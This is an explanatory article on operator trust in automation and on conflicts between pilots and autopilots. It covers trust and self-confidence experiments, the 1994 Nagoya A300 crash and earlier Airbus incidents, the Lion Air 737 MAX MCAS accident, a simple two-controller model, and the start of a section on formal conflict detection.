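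An operator's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See describe two other ways trust can be imprecise. When trust has poor resolution, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. When trust has low functional specificity, it does not distinguish between the automation's functions and modes. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot in every mode because it usually limits the aircraft's pitch, even though one mode does not.

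Lee and Moray studied trust using a simulated pasteurization plant, where participants could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and the experimenters introduced a pump fault on trials 26 and 40. This and later research found that trust rises after automation succeeds and falls much more after it fails.

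Lee continued this work in a doctoral dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which reports four experiments on a simulated plant of the same kind. In the first, the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials. In the second, Lee compared operators' trust in the automatic controllers with their self-confidence in controlling the plant manually. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control. When Lee repeated the experiment with different faults, the model again described the operators' choices, and their individual biases matched their general attitudes toward automation.

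The usual summary of these findings is that people take over when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. This rule also explains why people sometimes use poor automation. *Understanding Is Key* reports that participants in the pasteurization studies turned to unreliable automation when they could not manage the plant by hand, for instance during faults.

Trust on its own only weakly predicts how much people depend on automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and their dependence on it. The correlations ranged from –0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. The three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study were all slightly negative.

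Patton's average and Lee's much higher figures measure different things. Patton's correlations mostly show whether people who report more trust than others also use the automation more. Lee modeled the same operators over time and allowed for each person's bias toward automatic or manual control. Models of this type also use earlier values to predict later ones, so part of the close fit may reflect operators' tendency to leave the controls as they were. Lee's results support the idea that changes in trust and self-confidence help explain when a particular operator takes over, but they do not show that a trust questionnaire will identify which pilots are likely to intervene.

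Patton's own experiments also support comparing trust with self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, participants used the automation more when their trust in it was higher and their self-confidence was lower. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second task, detecting hostile ships, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In a third experiment, use depended on how demanding participants found the work and on changes in the difference between their trust and self-confidence.

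Operators' confidence in themselves can be as badly calibrated as their trust in automation. Patton cites Victor Riley's finding that self-confidence influenced people's use of automation but did not accurately reflect their competence. Riley also found no correlation between how accurately people performed a task by hand and how much they used automation for it. An operator who takes control may therefore judge the automation's abilities fairly well but misjudge their own.

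Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied these questions in "Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks" (2000), which applied adaptive automation to urgent faults in process control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists this study among those in which trust rose after successes and fell after failures. According to Patton, operators were also more confident in their own performance if they had done the task manually before using the automation. By Lee's rule, they should then have been more willing to take over.

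A 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues complicates this prediction. It found that trust minus self-confidence was lower among people who used the automation first, which would make them readier to take over, although Patton presents it as a similar result. The two findings are compatible only if the order of practice also changed trust, so basing a training program on either one would be unwise.

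In Lee and Moray's plant, setting a pump to manual ended automatic control of it. The experiments can therefore help predict when people will want control, but not what happens when the automation stays active after they try to take it. On an aircraft where pushing the column leaves the autopilot engaged, a pilot who tries to take over can end up working against the autopilot.

### How failures change trust

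People can trust two equally reliable systems differently if the systems' failures follow different patterns. An automatic controller that is 90% reliable over a hundred trials might fail on every tenth trial or on ten in a row. *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2000) compared these patterns at the same total failure rate, measuring how long people took to make decisions and how often they intervened. Successive malfunctions reduced trust, while malfunctions at intervals had little effect. In a second experiment, experienced operators quickly regained the trust they had lost after a run of failures, while less experienced operators' trust fluctuated before it settled.

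A year earlier, the same three researchers had reported in *Trust in and use of automation* (Itoh, Abe and Tanaka, 1999) that after continuous malfunctions, operators eventually stopped relying on the automation, even in conditions it could easily handle. The longer the run of failures, the longer this lasted. After one malfunction or a few scattered ones, some operators stopped relying on it for difficult operations, but their trust returned quickly once conditions were normal. As scattered malfunctions accumulated, operators seemed to become less sensitive to them.

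Automation failures can mislead an operator whether they come in a run or are scattered. After a run of failures, a pilot or plant operator may take over from automation that is working properly again. When failures are frequent but scattered, the operator may treat each one as routine and be slow to intervene when it matters.

Disagreement can lower trust even when the automation is right. In 1999 work on automation that can take over urgent decisions, Itoh and colleagues, including Inagaki and Moray, used a model in which a person's current trust depends partly on previous trust and partly on recent events. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake and also when the person disagreed with a correct decision. This could make conflicts recur, because a pilot who wrongly overrules the autopilot may then trust it less and be quicker to overrule it next time.

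Itoh and colleagues also studied automation that takes a safety action and does not let the person intervene. Participants' trust ratings held steady if the automation was completely reliable and tended to fall if it was highly reliable but imperfect. Itoh and colleagues concluded that people's awareness of the situation is an important factor in whether they accept such automation.

The braking experiment by Inagaki and colleagues shows the opposite danger, in which people rely on automation that then fails. Twenty students drove a simulator whose cruise control could not brake hard enough for an emergency. In the first three trials, they had to decide for themselves when to brake. In the next seven, an alert told them as soon as the car ahead slowed rapidly. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked but the alert did not sound.

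| Trial | Mean time before braking |
|---|---|
| Trial 3, no alert available | 1.62 seconds |
| Trial 10, correct alert | 1.29 seconds |
| Trial 11, missed alert | 2.63 seconds |

Participants responded faster when the alert worked, but when it failed they responded a second slower than they had without it. At 30 kilometers per hour, a car travels more than 8 meters in that time. For ten participants, the alert failed again on the next trial. Their average response time fell from 3.25 seconds at the first failure to 1.73 seconds at the second, so a single failure had made them watch the road again.

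The participants' comments changed in the same way. Before the missed alert, 15 of 27 recorded comments described relying on alerts to judge the situation. Afterward only 6 of 28 did, and 20 described using the alerts to supplement or confirm the participant's own judgment. But ratings of the alerts recovered quickly, and Inagaki and colleagues warned designers not to assume that one failure would keep drivers vigilant. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) ran two simulator experiments on automated driving and also found that trust dropped after a malfunction and then recovered.

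Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them take longer to brake. Drivers may thus respond late if they trust a warning system too much and it fails to alert them, or if they trust it too little and it does alert them.

Recent experiments suggest that trust doesn't always follow reliability. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared groups whose automation became more or less reliable over the session and found no significant difference in trust between the groups or from one block of trials to the next. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* gave participants immediate feedback on their performance. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but it then declined in both groups and did not follow later changes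 in reliability. The findings from the plant and driving simulators may therefore depend on how noticeable each failure is, since a missed alert before a near-collision is hard to overlook but a gradual change in the proportion of correct answers may go unnoticed.

### What designers assume about the operator

The automation's model of its operator may be just a number in its program. A designer who makes the automation wait two seconds for a pilot or driver to respond is assuming how quick and attentive that person will be, much as Boeing made assumptions about how pilots would respond in the 737 MAX. The automation will apply the same assumption whether the person is alert, tired or busy.

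Inagaki and colleagues wrote out one such set of assumptions in a computer simulation of cruise control. The simulated driver begins in a normal, vigilant state. After the cruise control handles perhaps 10 or 20 events in a row perfectly, the driver moves one step toward complete faith in the system. When the car ahead comes alarmingly close, the driver moves one step back toward vigilance. There is also an inactive state at the bottom, which the driver never leaves.

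When the emergency alert sounds, a driver in the inactive state does not respond. A driver with complete faith in the system has an 80% chance of braking, after 2.7 to 3.3 seconds, and a 20% chance of panicking and doing nothing useful. Vigilant drivers and relaxed drivers with moderate trust always brake.

One design in the simulation applies an emergency brake if the driver has not responded within two seconds. Under the simulation's assumptions, this brake always acts before a driver who fully trusts the system. The twenty students in the simulator responded much faster, in 1.29 seconds on average with a working alert, but their trials lasted only about three minutes each, which gave them little time to become inattentive. A delay based on fast responses like these might cause the system to override a slower driver who was about to brake, while a delay that allowed for very slow responses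 might cause it to brake too late when the driver was not going to brake at all.

Some adaptive automation measures the operator's condition instead of assuming it. Pupil size and heart rate can continuously indicate mental workload, even when a supervisor is doing little that a computer could observe. Inagaki notes that operators may dislike constant monitoring, that the sensors can be expensive or react to small fluctuations, and that measurements come after the moment when the operator needed help. People also differ in how they cope with several tasks at once. Under the same load, one operator may have capacity to spare while another is at the limit, so an algorithm designed for the average operator may suit neither.

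Other models are designed to predict when an operator will be overloaded. One approach treats the pilot as a single server with a queue of tasks, like a shop with one clerk. A large error on a flight display goes to the front of the queue. Another approach is based on the mental resources each task needs. Two tasks that both require verbal processing are more likely to interfere with each other than a verbal task and a spatial one. These models can estimate whether a pilot is too busy, but not what the pilot is trying to do.

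### Inferring what the operator wants

To work out an operator's intentions, a computer has to interpret actions. Inagaki describes a method that William Rouse and colleagues published in the late 1980s:

1. The computer compares the operator's actions with a set of scripts, which are stored sequences of actions for known tasks.
2. If the actions fit a script, the computer treats them as explained.
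3. If they do not, it looks for a plan that would explain them and is consistent with the operator's known goals. If it finds one, it activates the scripts that belong to that plan.
4. If it finds no such plan, it passes the actions to an error monitor as a possible mistake.

An ordinary autopilot does not infer the pilot's intent. In the Nagoya accident, the autopilot was in go-around mode and treated the pilot's push on the column as a disturbance to overcome. A system that inferred intent might have recognized the push as part of a landing. The pilot's intent would still have been difficult to infer, because the pilot had unintentionally selected go-around, which conflicted with the push. Following the latest action would have been right at Nagoya, but it would be wrong whenever the latest action was the slip.

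Automation can more safely infer what an operator wants when almost any sensible intention would lead to the same conclusion. After the Cali accident, for example, Inagaki proposed that the speed brakes retract automatically when the pilot applies maximum thrust. The computer would not need a detailed model of the pilot, because the command for maximum thrust makes the earlier command to extend the speed brakes pointless.

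An operator can tell the computer what he or she plans to do, or the computer can predict the operator's actions from a model of that person's performance. Joel Greenstein and Mark Revesman compared these approaches, called dialogue-based and model-based communication, in 1986. In the model-based approach, the computer uses its predictions to choose its own actions so that they minimize some overall penalty. Inagaki's summary of the results is that dialogue produced a more precise understanding and greater awareness of the situation but could add to the operator's workload. Prediction may add no work, but it can cause new surprises if the model does not fit the operator, or if the operator's performance changes and the model isn't updated.

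Operators have the least time to answer questions about their intentions when they most need help. Rouse argued that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. A crew can tell the computer about a planned descent well in advance, but in an emergency they may not be able to explain why they have changed the plan, which is often when the computer's information about their intentions is out of date.

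The time available also depends on the vehicle. The enhanced ground proximity warning system, which compares an aircraft's position with a terrain database, gives its most urgent warnings about 20 to 30 seconds before a potential conflict with the ground. According to Inagaki, a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact. A driver cannot answer a question in that time, so a designer has to decide beforehand what the system should infer if the driver does not brake.

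## How opposing commands build up in flight

In the two control loops that Inagaki describes, the pilot and the autopilot treat each other's inputs as disturbances. The autopilot measures only how far the aircraft is from its target, so it corrects for a push on the column as it would for a gust of wind. That alone might only make the opposing inputs balance, but they grow because both sides keep adding to their corrections as long as an error remains, and an aircraft held between two targets reaches neither.

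### Nagoya, April 26, 1994

A China Airlines Airbus A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night with 271 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the last minutes from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. The weather was good, and the investigators found no failure in the aircraft that contributed to the accident. The first officer was flying by hand while the captain monitored. The first officer had 1,624 flight hours, about 1,034 of them on this type.

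At 20:14:05, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet. The lever sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around that knob. Thrust increased, and the flight director, which computes guidance for the pilots and shares its modes with the autopilot, switched to go-around mode. The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it". The first officer pushed the column and reduced the thrust a little, but the aircraft leveled off at about 1,040 feet, above the glide path to the runway.

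At 20:14:18, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, but neither pilot clearly mentioned it on the recording. The Commission could not determine who did it, though the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a later review of the accident, attributes the action to the first officer. The Commission thought the crew probably wanted the autopilots' help returning to the glide path. The flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode while the first officer was already holding the elevator 3.5 degrees nose-down.

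The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004), on a different A300-600 incident, describes how automatic trim normally works on this type. The autopilot moves the elevator first, and after a short delay the trim system adjusts the stabilizer. At Nagoya the first officer's push interrupted this sequence halfway. A pilot pushing forward with about 20 kilograms of force could mechanically disconnect the autopilot's actuator from the elevator, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. As long as the first officer kept the aircraft from climbing, the autopilot kept trimming nose-up.

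| Time | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 5.3° | 0–1° | The first officer triggers the go-around lever |
| 20:14:18 | 5.3° | 3.5° | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| about 20:14:37 | 12.3° | 8.5° | The stabilizer stops close to its limit, at 880 feet |
| 20:14:49 | 12.3° | 9–10° | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, at 700 feet |
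| 20:14:57 | 12.3° | 9.9° | Stall protection calls for full thrust, at 570 feet |
| 20:15:03 | 12.3° | close to its limit | The captain takes control, at about 510 feet |
| 20:15:11 | 12.3° | at its limit | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust |

For some of this time, the pushing appeared to work. The nose-down elevator canceled the effect of the stabilizer, and when the first officer reduced the thrust further, the aircraft began to descend. The NTSB (1994) noted in a letter to the FAA that the crew got the aircraft close to the glide path by overriding the autopilot. The captain could see the runway, and the Commission thought he was probably looking outside to judge the descent, from where the approach would have seemed to be improving. But the stabilizer, with the elevators attached to it, has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so each degree of its travel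 has much more effect, and the pilot was using up the elevators' travel to counter it.

After the autopilots were disconnected, the stabilizer stayed where they had left it, so the aircraft did not return to normal. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The aircraft had slowed to 127 knots, and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was rising. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall, which means they lose much of their lift. When it passed 11.5 degrees, an automatic stall protection called alpha floor set the engines to maximum thrust. On an aircraft with engines under its wings, a sudden increase in thrust raises the nose, so a second automatic function was now working against the crew, and the pitch angle rose by 9.5 degrees to 18 degrees.

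The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, apparently still planning to land. The nose kept rising. At 20:15:11, with the nose at 21.5 degrees, he decided to go around and added thrust, which raised the nose further. According to the Commission, he could bring the nose down by pushing the column, trimming the stabilizer back or reducing thrust. He was already pushing as far as he could. He trimmed only in short bursts, which suggested to the Commission that he did not know the stabilizer's position. At a pitch of 40 degrees he reduced thrust again, but within a few seconds one of the pilots had pushed the thrust levers forward.

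The nose rose to 52.6 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The aircraft peaked at about 1,730 feet and hit the ground beside the runway at 20:15:45, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. All seven survivors were passengers. The autopilots had opposed the pilot for 31 seconds, but they were off for the last 56 seconds before impact.

### What the two pilots knew

According to Inagaki's account of Nagoya, cited earlier, the pilot knew the autopilot was in go-around mode. The Commission was less certain. The captain read the mode correctly and pointed it out to the first officer at 20:14:30 and 20:14:45. But the label had shown go-around since before anyone engaged the autopilots, so a pilot could read it correctly and still believe that the first officer was flying by hand.

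The Commission considered three explanations for the captain's repeated instructions to push. He may not have known the autopilots were engaged. He may have known, but believed that the first officer had canceled the go-around mode. Or he may have thought a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, as he might have concluded from flying Boeing 747s. The A300-600R also allowed a supervisory override while the autopilot was capturing the radio beams that lead to the runway. The Commission suspected that experience with this function had led the crew to think they could override the autopilot throughout an approach.

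Go-around mode was hard to cancel. The crew had to select both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode, and neither could be land mode. Pressing the land button did nothing, and the Commission thought this was probably all the crew had done. At 20:14:58 the captain, puzzled, asked whether the aircraft was in land mode. The operating manual would not have helped much. According to it, selecting a vertical mode disengaged go-around mode. Doing so did remove the words "GO AROUND" from the display, but part of the function remained active until the pilot changed the lateral mode as well.

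Each pilot also had only part of the information. The captain saw the mode label but did not have his hands on the column. The first officer felt an abnormally strong resistance but did not report it until after he had disconnected the autopilots. The Commission attributed the delay to stress, because he had triggered the lever by mistake and the captain was now giving him one instruction after another. Each clue had an innocent explanation on its own, but from both together the pilots might have realized that something was opposing their commands.

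The voice recorder picked up the sound of the first officer pressing the trim switch on his control wheel three times during the contest. He was presumably trying to relieve the force on the column, but the switch had no effect with the autopilots engaged. Either he did not know they were on, or he knew and pressed it out of habit. If he did not know, he seems to have worked it out within half a minute, because he eventually disconnected them.

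No alert sounded when the autopilot moved the stabilizer. The trim wheels turned and two indicators showed the stabilizer's position, but these were on the pedestal between the seats, outside a pilot's normal view and hard to read in the dark. In an earlier version of the design, a sound called the "whooler" played whenever the stabilizer moved, whether a pilot or the autopilot was trimming it. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive sounding during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound from automatic flight altogether. Pilots then heard it only when they were trimming the aircraft themselves and already knew the stabilizer was moving.

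### What the designers had assumed

According to the FAA, the designers assumed that crews would not keep working against an engaged autopilot for long. The override was meant for brief use, to let a pilot overpower a malfunctioning autopilot. In land and go-around modes, no amount of force on the column disconnected the autopilot, but in most other modes a force of 15 kilograms did. Depending on the mode, the same push could therefore end automatic control, assist it or oppose it.

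The manufacturer's manual cautioned that, in these two modes, overriding the autopilot would not cancel its trim commands and might lead to a hazardous situation. But the Commission found the passage confusing, because the manual presented the override as a protection against a faulty autopilot and also told pilots not to work against one that was operating normally. It did not explain how to tell the two apart, and a pilot whose aircraft would not descend could reasonably suspect a fault.

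Training did not make up for this. In late 1992 the first officer took a simulator course whose checklist included a demonstration of misusing the autopilot in a go-around. The instructor marked the item as done, but the Commission could not establish what the training involved. The captain's checklist earlier that year did not include the item, and French and Taiwanese officials said the simulator he used could not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

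A software change that Airbus recommended in June 1993 would probably have prevented the accident. It would have disconnected the autopilot if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines judged the change not urgent and planned to install it whenever a flight control computer needed repair, but none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The Commission blamed this partly on Airbus, which had labeled the change "Recommended" and had not explained its background clearly, and on the French authorities, who did not make it compulsory until four months after the accident.

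The Japanese Commission listed twelve factors in the crash. About half involve the design of the lever, the missing warning, the unclear manual, the stall protection or the modification. The others include the captain's late takeover and poor coordination between the pilots. The FAA's review therefore gives a narrow reading of the Commission's conclusions when it states that the investigation focused mainly on crew errors. The NTSB, writing before the Japanese inquiry was complete, thought that either an autopilot that disconnected or a warning of stabilizer movement would probably have prevented the crash.

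### The same contest, three times before

Airbus had reason to doubt the assumption about brief overrides. In March 1985, evidently believing the autopilot was off, the crew of an A300-600 pushed the aircraft below the altitude the autopilot was holding. The stabilizer went fully nose-up and the elevators fully nose-down, and when the crew added power, the nose rose to 24 degrees. Near Helsinki in January 1989, a captain accidentally triggered the go-around levers, as happened at Nagoya, and pushed on the column to spare the passengers an abrupt climb. The aircraft's nose rose to 35.5 degrees and its speed fell to 94 knots before the pilots recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

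The most extreme case took place at Moscow on February 11, 1991. An A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching on autopilot when a controller told the crew to go around, and they deliberately selected go-around mode. The aircraft was light and climbed quickly, so the pilot pushed the column to keep the nose from rising too far. The autopilot trimmed against the push until the elevators were 14 degrees nose-down and the stabilizer 12 degrees nose-up.

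As the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot changed to a mode in which force on the column would disconnect it. The crew were still pushing, so it disconnected, with the stabilizer still nose-up and the engines at high thrust. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived to about 1,500 feet and climbed steeply again. It repeated this cycle, reaching 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew regained control after they reduced thrust and unintentionally operated the electric trim, and nobody was injured.

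A crew and an autopilot can give opposing commands even when both are flying the same maneuver. The Moscow crew objected only to how steeply the autopilot was flying it. Their misunderstanding was also partly the reverse of the one suspected at Nagoya. They believed the autopilot was still engaged after it had disconnected, and they struggled for minutes against a stabilizer that was not moving.

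An incident near Paris in September 1994 shows that the stabilizer and elevator can become dangerously opposed even with the autopilot off. The pilot of an A310 had disconnected the autopilot, but the automatic thrust control was still on and increased power when the aircraft exceeded the speed limit for its flaps. The pilot then trimmed nose-up for about ten seconds while pushing the column nose-down. The nose rose to 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled, but the crew recovered and landed. The official account attributes the opposed surfaces to the pilot's trimming.

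After the 1985 incident, Airbus changed the software so that force on the column would disconnect the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode, where the next two incidents occurred. Airbus told operators about all three incidents, but the Commission found the technical explanation insufficient. France's Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents, in a recommendation that refers to Helsinki and Moscow, asked for a study of how to preserve the pilot's priority over automatic systems in all circumstances.

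### A model of two controllers

A small model, constructed here as an illustration and not fitted to any flight, shows why the inputs grow even when the aircraft seems steady. Let *y* be the pitch angle in degrees. It is the sum of the pilot's contribution, *h*, and the autopilot's, *a*. The pilot's goal is a pitch of *rₕ* and the autopilot's is *rₐ*. Each changes its contribution at a rate proportional to the error it has to correct:

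- *y* = *h* + *a*
- *h*′ = *k*(*rₕ* − *y*)
- *a*′ = *k*(*rₐ* − *y*)

The prime marks a rate of change per second, and *k* sets how quickly each side responds. Adding the last two equations gives the rate of change of the pitch:

*y*′ = *k*(*rₕ* + *rₐ* − 2*y*)

This is zero when *y* = (*rₕ* + *rₐ*)/2, so the pitch settles midway between the goals. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate at which the two contributions move apart:

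*a*′ − *h*′ = *k*(*rₐ* − *rₕ*)

This equation does not contain the pitch, so the gap between the contributions widens at a constant rate whatever the aircraft is doing. Once the pitch has settled, the contributions grow in opposite directions, each at a rate of *k*|*rₕ* − *rₐ*|/2.

Suppose that *k* is 0.1 per second, the pilot's goal is −3 degrees and the autopilot's is +5. The pitch settles at +1, and each contribution grows by 0.4 degrees per second. Starting from zero, the model gives these values:

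| Seconds | Pilot's contribution | Autopilot's contribution | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | −1.7° | +2.3° | +0.6° |
| 20 | −7.5° | +8.5° | +1.0° |
| 30 | −11.5° | +12.5° | +1.0° |

Between 20 and 30 seconds, the pitch hardly changes while each side adds another 4 degrees of input. A pilot watching only the pitch would see an aircraft slightly nose-high and barely responding to the controls. The danger lies in the size of the opposing inputs, which the attitude indicator does not show.

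If the pilot lets go of the column after 20 seconds, the contribution of −7.5 degrees disappears and the pitch jumps to +8.5. This overshoots the autopilot's target, so the autopilot has to bring the nose back down to +5. A similar jump occurred in the thrust of an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in September 1993. According to the FAA, the automatic system had begun a go-around, and the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand to continue the landing. One lever slipped from his grip and went to full forward thrust. With the other engines in reverse, the aircraft swerved off the runway and came to rest in a lagoon.

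If the autopilot disengages, the effect depends on whether its contribution disappears too. If it does, the pitch drops to −7.5 degrees, well below what the pilot wanted. If the contribution stays in place, as a stabilizer does, the pitch remains at +1 at first, and the pilot has to increase the push from −7.5 to −11.5 degrees to reach the goal of −3. The first officer at Nagoya was in a similar position when he reported that he still could not push the nose down.

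Limits make the outcome worse. Suppose the pilot's contribution cannot go beyond −10 degrees. During the contest, the pilot reaches that limit after about 26 seconds. After that, only the autopilot can increase its contribution, and the pitch climbs from +1 toward +5 degrees. If the autopilot instead disconnects at 20 seconds and its contribution stays in effect, the pilot can bring the pitch down to −1.5 degrees but not to −3.

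The inputs grow steadily only if both sides accumulate their corrections. If the pilot instead pushed in proportion to the error, without pushing harder while the error stayed the same, the autopilot would slowly bring the pitch to its own target of +5, and both inputs would stop growing. Real pilots probably do some of each. If both sides accumulate corrections but one responds faster, the pitch settles nearer that side's goal, and the two inputs still keep growing in opposite directions.

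The model omits much of what made the Nagoya accident fatal. It has no airspeed, so the aircraft cannot slow down or stall, and no engines to push the nose up. Pitch responds to the controls immediately, and the pilot has no reaction time and no ability to stop and ask what is wrong. In the real accident, the stabilizer stopped near its limit before the elevator reached full travel. In the model, the pilot would then have begun to overcome the automation, but the aircraft's nose actually kept rising as it lost speed. The stabilizer's average movement of about 0.39 degrees per second is close to the model's 0.4, but this is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, since the first describes the angle of a control surface and the second a contribution to pitch.

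### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and both crews had fought automatic trim that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The trim commands came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737 model.

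*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, concentrates on the Lion Air flight. As at Nagoya, a pilot used the control column to oppose a moving stabilizer, but the conflict began and developed differently.

| | Nagoya | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the stabilizer moved | The autopilots were in a mode that the crew had selected by accident | MCAS responded to a false reading of the angle of attack |
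| Direction | Nose-up | Nose-down |
| Opposing force on the column | Did not stop the trim | Did not stop the trim |
| Trim switches on the control wheel | Had no effect while the autopilots were engaged | Stopped the movement and reversed it |
| How the opposition grew | Continuously, for about 18 seconds | In more than 20 separate movements |

At Nagoya, the automation acted on accurate data about the aircraft and a command the crew had given unintentionally. On the Lion Air flight, the crew gave no such command. A sensor on the left side indicated far too high an angle of attack, so MCAS lowered the nose even though the aircraft was flying normally. This conflict arose from wrong data about the state of the aircraft, which accurate information about what the pilots intended and what MCAS was doing would not have corrected.

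Boeing deliberately designed MCAS so that pulling back on the column would not stop it. The 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor, at the base of the control column, that stops the electric trim motor if a pilot moves the column against the trim. If a faulty autopilot trims the nose up, for example, pushing the column forward stops the trim. In 1994 the NTSB listed cutouts of this kind among the protections that set Boeing and Douglas aircraft apart from the A300. But MCAS was meant to make the column feel heavier as a pilot pulled it back, so MCAS had to keep trimming during the pull. Boeing therefore disabled the floor switch whenever MCAS was active.

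Pulling back on the controls would stop a runaway movement caused by the autopilot but not the same movement caused by MCAS, and the cockpit gave no clear sign of which system was responsible. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism, meaning that the pilot cannot predict behavior that the designer can predict completely.

The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew, flying after the first accident, "supposedly knew about MCAS", according to Barshi and colleagues, and had received a reminder of how to disable it. With the floor switch out of action, the design depended on pilots to recognize an unwanted nose-down movement and either counter it with the thumb switches on the control wheel or disable the electric trim. The second crash is evidence that telling pilots about MCAS was not enough, but it does not show which part of the response failed.

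The expected response might be manageable on its own, but the Lion Air crew faced several problems before MCAS acted. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating his control column to warn of a stall, and it continued throughout the flight. Seconds after liftoff, alerts appeared for disagreements between the left and right instruments in altitude, airspeed and control feel. The 737 has separate sensors and computers for each pilot's side, and the crew has to work out which side is correct.

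The captain asked the first officer to carry out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond, and later had trouble finding the checklist. There is no evidence that the crew completed it. If they had, they could have found the working airspeed indicator and realized that they were not about to stall.

MCAS operated only with the flaps up, so the crew unknowingly armed it when they retracted the flaps, as they would after any normal takeoff. After the first nose-down movement, the captain had the flaps extended again and restored the trim. If the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would not have activated again and the aircraft could have landed safely. But the flaps were retracted again, for reasons that are not clear from the recorded conversation.

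From then on, the captain used the thumb switch to reverse the trim after each activation. There had been 21 activations by the time he asked the first officer to take over. In the two-controller model, the opposition grows steadily. Here it did not accumulate as long as the captain fully undid each movement, because the switch moved the stabilizer itself back. If a pilot undid only 80% of each movement, the stabilizer would be out of position by the equivalent of one full activation after five rounds.

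The captain handed over an aircraft that was in trim, without telling the first officer that he had been trimming constantly to keep it that way. MCAS activated again, the first officer used the thumb switch too little to compensate, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The handover failed much as the one at Nagoya had, where the captain took over without knowing the stabilizer's position. In both cockpits, only the pilot who had been working against the trim could feel it before the handover.

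Barshi and colleagues suggest that fear and stress narrowed the pilots' attention, and that the captain may not have been fully aware of his own trimming while the column shook. This fits the delays and the unfinished checklist, but it is inferred from the pilots' behavior, since they did not describe their state of mind on the recording. The conflict between the column's two behaviors is more certain because it follows from the design. Barshi and colleagues argue that designers could have found this conflict before the aircraft flew if they had written out how the trim system worked and compared that with what a pilot would expect. They could then have added a clear mode display or an alert, or taught pilots about the difference.

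## Finding conflicts with a formal model

Even a few autopilot modes can follow one another in many orders, so designers have many cases to check when they compare the autopilot's behavior with a pilot's expectations. A formal model describes the system precisely enough for a computer to search those orders for conflicts before anyone flies the aircraft, but designers must first define exactly what counts as a conflict.

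*What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines a conflict as performing actions that are incoherent for the system as a whole, meaning that they tend to bring it to different states. Each action may make sense within the plan of the person or machine taking it. The incoherence counts as a conflict only if it matters, for instance to safety or the success of the mission.

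Three classes of conflict can arise when two agents, such as a pilot and an autopilot, control one aircraft. In a logical conflict, the agents' goals contradict each other. For example, the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent wants to climb to 6,000 feet while the other wants to descend to 2,000. In a physical conflict, the goals are independent but compete for a resource. One agent controls the climb and the other the turn, and the engines may not have enough thrust for both. In a knowledge conflict, the agents have the same goal but different information. Both want to reach 5,000 feet, but the first estimates that the aircraft is at 6,000 feet and the second that it is at 4,000, so the first descends and the second climbs.

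Depending on the class of conflict, the solution may be to compromise between goals, share the resource, or give both sides the same information. Real events can fit more than one class. The Nagoya crash involved contradictory goals, but only because the pilot had accidentally selected go-around.

In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) measures the distance between the operator's and the automation's observations, interpretations and actions in industrial process control. In the knowledge conflict above, the observations differ by 2,000 feet. A growing distance could warn of a conflict before anyone acts, but measuring it requires expressing the operator's view as a number, which Wen acknowledges is difficult. Pizziol and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using Petri nets to model the actions each side can take.

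### How a Petri net works

A Petri net is a diagram that shows which conditions hold as events occur. Circles, called places, stand for conditions such as "the autopilot is holding altitude". A dot, called a token, sits in a place while its condition holds. Bars, called transitions, stand for events. Arrows link places to transitions and transitions to places.

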